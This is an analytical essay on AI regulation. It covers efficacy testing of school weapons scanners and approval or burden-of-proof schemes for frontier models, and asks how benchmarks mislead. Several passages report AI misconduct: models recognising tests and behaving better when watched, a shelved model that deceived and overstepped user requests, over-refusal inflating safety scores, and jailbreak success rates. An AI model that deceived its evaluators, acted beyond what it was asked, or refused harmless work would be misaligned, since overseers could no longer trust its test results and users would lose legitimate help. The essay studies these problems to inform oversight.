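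Before using such a system, an agency must test it to identify its potential risks and benefits, according to the National Law Review. The memorandum also names efficacy among the risks that agencies must manage, as Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* points out. On this point, the memorandum comes closer than the AI Act to what the AI Now Institute wanted. If an agency can't adequately reduce a system's risks, it must stop using the system, according to AGORA's copy of *Memo 25-21* (2025).

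Agencies can waive these practices, but they must track the waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. This is a sensible way to handle an urgent need, because the public can at least see that an agency has accepted more uncertainty about a system's performance. But the agency that wants the system also tests it and decides whether the results are good enough.

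| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | M-25-21, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Makers and users of the systems | US federal agencies |
| Accuracy | "Appropriate" level, stated in the instructions | Tests before use and monitoring afterwards |
| Benefit | No proof required | Tests must identify potential benefits, with no set minimum |
| Exceptions | Many systems already on the market | Waivers, which agencies must disclose |
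| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | Agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance |
| Gun detectors in local schools | Probably outside, under the draft guidelines | Outside, because local districts aren't federal agencies |

A state could borrow from both. It could require sellers to publish the share of test guns their product catches and the share of students it wrongly flags, as the AI Act would for a high-risk system. It could also require each district to say what benefit it expects, and to publish its reasons if it buys without a test.

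### Whether imperfect detection is better than none

Supporters of lighter rules argue that a scanner doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Chuck Efstration, the sponsor of Georgia's bill, points out that courthouses screen visitors even though someone might leave a door open. His district includes Apalachee High School, where a student is accused of killing four people in September 2024. Students from the school told legislators that the detectors installed since then made them feel safe. In March 2026 an AI detector in Nashville found a loaded handgun in a student's backpack. On this view, if schools had to wait for proof that detectors prevent shootings, they would wait many years, and guns would get in meanwhile.

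The argument is right that shootings are too rare for a trial of reasonable size to prove a detector's effect on them, so nobody should demand that proof, and that a detector can be useful even if it misses some guns. But it assumes that the alternative is no detection, when a district could spend the same money on metal detectors, hand searches or more staff. An ordinary metal detector might well have caught the handgun in Nashville too. The students' relief is a real benefit, but they would feel the same relief with a scanner that detected nothing, until it first failed.

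Schools also have more than one entrance, and a better scanner at the main one cannot detect guns brought in through the others. In April 2024 a student in Dallas walked through a metal detector with a gun and later shot a classmate, which the school police blamed on human error. A year later another student shot four people at the same school after entering through a side door that a classmate had opened.

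To show that imperfect detection helps, a state would need to count guns as well as alarms. The number found at the door may rise only because staff are searching more bags, so a better measure is the number found inside after the doors have opened. The Swedish breast-screening trial similarly counted the cancers that appeared after a clear result. Suppose that schools without scanners find one gun a year for every 20 schools, roughly the rate suggested by Baltimore County's three guns by mid-November 2023. A trial would then need about 900 schools in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall by half. No single district could run such a trial, but a large state that had decided to put scanners in every school could do so by installing them in random order.

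Until then, a district with a serious gun problem could reasonably buy scanners without knowing whether they will reduce violence. But before buying, it should know how many guns the scanners miss, which it can test in an afternoon, and who will call the police after a false alarm.

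## General-purpose models, which have no single use to be tested for

School staff can test a weapons scanner in an afternoon because it has one use. A *general-purpose model*, also called a foundation model, is an AI model that many companies build products on and that its maker doesn't sell for any particular task. One company may use it to draft legal letters and another to repair software, and a teenager may confide in it. A regulator therefore has no single intended use to test it against. People also fear that the most capable models, known as *frontier* models, could cause catastrophes, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate how likely those are.

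### Why one trial can't settle the matter

OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, summarise research, analyse scientific data, build a website and test software. A buyer can't learn from this list how often the model gets these tasks right or how much time it saves.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of how well models operate a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. This is evidence of efficacy, but it compares the model only with the company's own older product. A firm that wants its customer records kept accurately needs to know how the model compares with its present staff, and what happens when the model fails. If the model abandons a task, somebody loses a few minutes, but a wrong record that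 nobody notices may do far more harm.

The balance of benefit and harm also depends on what people use the model for. Suppose it does 100 units of good per million conversations about programming and 300 units of harm per million conversations about emotional problems. If 20 percent of conversations are about emotional problems and the rest are about programming, the net result per million is 80 − 60, or 20 units of good. If the emotional share rises to 30 percent, the result is 70 − 90, or 20 units of harm. The developer learns the real mix only after release, and it can change whenever somebody builds a new product on the model.

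Catastrophic harms are even harder to test for. The death rate from driverless cars can at least be compared with the rate from human driving, but nobody knows the yearly chance that someone will use an AI model to start an epidemic. If a model would lead to such a disaster once in ten years on average, it would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through its first year without one, so a disaster-free first year would be almost no evidence of safety.

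### Approving the product or the model inside it

Experts whom the AI Now Institute brought together to discuss an "FDA for AI" doubted that approval could work for foundation models. In a 2024 memo on the meeting, the institute concluded that the FDA's approach carries over best to applications, which testers can check for safety and efficacy. For foundation models, it saw "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying every possible harm in advance. It suggested that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide. At a minimum, it wanted developers to document their models and training data so that others could test the applications.

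This division of labour works for a medical chatbot, because its maker has to say what it is for. But it doesn't cover harms that arise outside approved applications. For example, someone might ask for help with a weapon from a general chatbot that no specialist agency reviews.

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposes to fill that gap by requiring developers to satisfy a regulator before they release a model, with outside auditors checking their evidence. High-risk uses would need a second approval from the agency that already oversees the field. The report, which draws on interviews with 20 experts, found foundation models at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel. The institute concedes that the FDA judges products in narrow contexts, so a similar review could miss unexpected abilities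 or risks to society as a whole. It also warns that the cost of compliance could favour the largest companies.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a more detailed procedure, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a large computing threshold. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would develop, and adopt agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use. The process starts before training because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, without ever selling it.

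Under this plan, approval depends on demonstrated safety, not on benefit. Aircraft regulators can leave usefulness largely to airlines, which are expert buyers and can measure fuel costs. The regulators also know what an aircraft has to do. *Certified Safe* includes writing a complete list of requirements, and reliable experiments for each, among its five main challenges. That is close to the problem AI Now called potentially intractable. The disagreement is partly about whether better testing methods could solve it.

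*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, examines whether approval regulation, in which a government grants a licence only after a minimum of experiments, would suit frontier AI. A model is harder to define as a product than a drug, which is a fixed substance, because other companies modify the model and connect it to tools. Responsibility is spread among many organisations, and harm can pass from one system or person to others. The most serious problem is that nobody can give credible probabilities for some harms. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying the FDA would fit frontier AI badly, but that experience with other rules and better tests could make approval more workable. Their caution seems right, because a regulator can't base licences on experiments that nobody has designed yet.

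### Making the government prove the danger

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed nearly the opposite of approval. In June 2026 it called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court. Independent evaluators would examine the models and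 report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but the developer could choose and pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose tests leave a one-in-five chance that a model would enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. *Certified Safe* would block the release because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe. Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government, which probably hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, so the developer could release it.

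Unlike *Certified Safe*, the draft counts benefit. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The court would consider that danger anyway, because the government has to prove it first, but the judge would be weighing a certain loss to users against a risk that officials had struggled to measure.

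Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, because it sets standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Similarly, when schools bought weapons scanners, the party with the most information had the least reason to look for faults.

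Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused. He compared that power with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also said that the company would revise the draft's limits on state laws and that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

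His concern about abuse has some basis. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 without any public explanation, so outsiders could not check whether officials had good evidence. Anthropic responded by blocking access for all users.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that the episode did lasting damage but concludes from it that officials should have a formal power to block a model first, followed by a quick challenge in court. He notes that even workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order without notice. A short block with published reasons and an early hearing would address much of Cimino's concern. If officials blocked a model wrongly, users would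 lose a few weeks of access to it and could usually keep using the old one.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models without first requiring approval or proof of danger. Since August 2025, they have had to document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 calls on makers of these models to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept.

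Nobody has to show that the model is useful, but the information given to other companies could still help them test for efficacy. For example, a hospital supplier that knows a model's weaknesses can design better tests of its own product.

| Proposal or law | Who must prove what | Where benefit counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now's memo | Makers of applications show that each product is safe and works | In judging each application |
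| Ada Lovelace Institute | Developers satisfy a regulator before release, and high-risk uses need a second approval | Most naturally at the second approval |
| *Certified Safe* | Developers meet each safety requirement by experiment | Not part of the test |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government proves imminent danger in court | As a reason not to block |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks, without prior approval | Not part of the duties on models |

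All these arrangements depend on tests, whether a developer uses them to prove safety or an official uses them to prove danger.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A developer can report a better safety score when it has only made a more capable model. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). For a large set of language models, they combined each model's results on knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score, then measured how closely safety benchmark results correlated with it. Several well-known benchmarks, including one for truthfulness and one for moral judgement, correlated closely with capability. Resistance to manipulative prompts correlated much less, and more capable models tended to have more of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

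A regulator that set a pass mark on a benchmark of the first kind would in effect require models to be more capable. That might make matters worse, because the model most able to pass could also be the most able to help a terrorist.

A close link between a safety benchmark and capability isn't always a flaw, though. A chatbot that knows more about medicines will recommend fewer wrong doses, which makes it both safer and more effective. But this improvement isn't evidence about a different hazard, such as whether the chatbot will deceive its user. A regulator should therefore ask what each benchmark shows about a model beyond how capable it is.

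Benchmarks can also have more ordinary flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has begun reviewing them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group verified one of the eight benchmarks it had recently examined, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

A model can also score well on safety tests by over-refusing, which means rejecting harmless requests along with harmful ones. OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, contains 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Models that rejected more of the harmful requests generally rejected more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Much of what looked like better safety was therefore a greater readiness to refuse.

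Later work suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so a test that recorded only successful attacks would have approved it. In automated tests of a revised version, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If real, the increase would mean 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. The filters also raised computing costs by about 24 percent. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the rates are out of date.

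### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is only useful if the model behaves the same way outside it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, comments that it was being tested appeared far more often in its output than in that of earlier models. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

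If a model can recognise tests, the statistics that a regulator would normally rely on become weaker. Suppose a model completes 3,000 simulated office tasks without deceiving anyone. By the 3/*n* rule, where *n* is the number of tasks, its true rate of deception should be no more than 1 in 1,000. But if the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the tasks it recognises provide no evidence about real use. If it recognises a share *a* of the tasks, the upper bound on the rate becomes 3 ÷ (*n*(1 − *a*)).

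| Share of 3,000 tests that the model recognises | Highest rate of deception not ruled out |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 1 in 500 |
| 80 percent | 1 in 200 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 10 |

The table describes the worst case, because many models behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. But the regulator usually doesn't know *a*, and models may recognise tests about catastrophe most easily, because those scenarios are the most dramatic. Running more tests of the same kind barely helps.

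If a model deceives testers even when it might suspect a test, there is good reason to expect it to deceive people in real use. Tests that a model can recognise are therefore better grounds for refusing a release than for allowing one. This is a reason to prefer proposals that let a regulator act on warning signs over those that treat a pass as proof.

Joint testing is a partial remedy because a request to tidy a spreadsheet looks less like a test than a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail an executive. Testers could give models ordinary work with a few obstacles, such as a missing file, and grade both the result and whether the model was honest about what it did. They could also check samples of real use after release, as the FDA proposes for medical devices.

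### A top rank and unfinished work

Benchmarks can also mislead about benefit. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent of the available marks.

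Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models often settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about using one model to grade another.

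*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, tested models on a different benchmark, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but rated it poor at software engineering. A buyer could find the same model in first place, level with its main rival, or 17 points behind it.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores and real usefulness differ. Designers often build benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare them with people. Designers also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch's tasks avoid some of these problems, but they are few and come from one small organisation, so a bank or a chip maker may learn more from GDPx.

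A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still be useful. Suppose an article takes a researcher ten hours to write. If a model produces a flawed draft that she can correct in four, it saves her six hours. If she needs eleven hours to find and fix its mistakes, she would do better without it. Neither a benchmark rank nor Epoch's marks can show whether the model saves time. A developer could find out by giving it to half of a company's researchers, chosen at random, and recording how long each group takes and the errors that remain in its work.

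### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although observers expected the model to be a major improvement, especially in doing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back.

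The expected benefit and the observed fault were closely related, because a model that carries on without asking finishes more tasks but sometimes does things its user never wanted. To judge the model, OpenAI would therefore need to know how much work users gained for each unauthorised action, and how much damage those actions did. Counting only completed tasks or only unauthorised actions would not have been enough.

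On the public evidence, the decision was good. The failures appeared in tests, which are more likely to understate deception than to overstate it. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two models, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. But outsiders don't know what standard the company set or how far the model fell short of it. They have to trust a company that earns money from releases to make the same choice when a delay would cost it more.

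### Whether any benefit can justify doubt about a catastrophe

Mowshowitz argues that weighing harms against benefits suits ordinary dangers, such as those in a factory, but not mistakes that nobody can undo. Taken to its limit, this means that no ordinary benefit could justify accepting any doubt about a catastrophic harm. The obvious reply is that if a model helps doctors diagnose illness and scientists find drugs, each month of delay will also mean the deaths of some people the model would have saved.

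One way to compare the two positions is to count expected deaths. Suppose a one-month delay causes 1,000 deaths, and developers use the month for tests and safeguards that reduce the chance of a disaster. The delay saves lives on balance if that reduction, multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill, is more than 1,000.

| Deaths in the disaster | Reduction in its probability that would justify the delay |
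|---|---|
| 50 | None is large enough |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million |

At the low end, ordinary benefits clearly matter. Fifty deaths is roughly the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, so it isn't absurd for a court to consider what users would lose if the government blocked a model. At the high end, Mowshowitz is nearly right, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh a thousand lives. (This counts only people alive now. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a still smaller reduction.)

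Delay also usually does less harm than it first appears to, because people can keep using existing models and lose only what the new one would add. If the old model already provides 90 percent of the benefit, a month's delay leads to 100 deaths in this example, and the risk reductions needed to justify it are ten times smaller than those in the last three rows. For a disaster that would kill 10 million people, lowering the probability by 1 in 100,000 would be enough.

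The argument for delaying a model because it might cause a catastrophe fails if nobody uses the delay to reduce the risk, or if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Developers can never remove all doubt about a model, so a rule that allowed none would ban every new model, including one that might help stop a pandemic. A small chance that a model will prevent a catastrophe should count as much as a small chance that it will cause one.

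Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 probability of disaster directly, since the 3/*n* rule would require 30,000 trials that could each have ended in one. Developers can instead test the steps that lead to a disaster, such as whether a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, how often its filters fail against skilled attackers, and whether it tries to avoid monitoring. If a model lacks the necessary knowledge, even when experts try hard to draw it out, testers have a fairly strong reason to rule out that route. If it has the knowledge, safety depends on the filters and the model's conduct, and evidence about conduct is weaker when the model recognizes that it is being tested.

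Regulators can often limit deliberate misuse without keeping the whole model off the market. Doctors and programmers rarely need help growing a dangerous virus, so a developer can release the model with that help blocked and offer it only to researchers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A regulator should then ask what share of dangerous requests get through and what share of legitimate ones the filters refuse. These restrictions wouldn't protect anyone from a model that escapes its developer's control or from thieves who copy it and remove the filters. Those dangers begin inside the company, before any customer has benefited, so a regulator has to ask for evidence about them before release, and in some cases before training.
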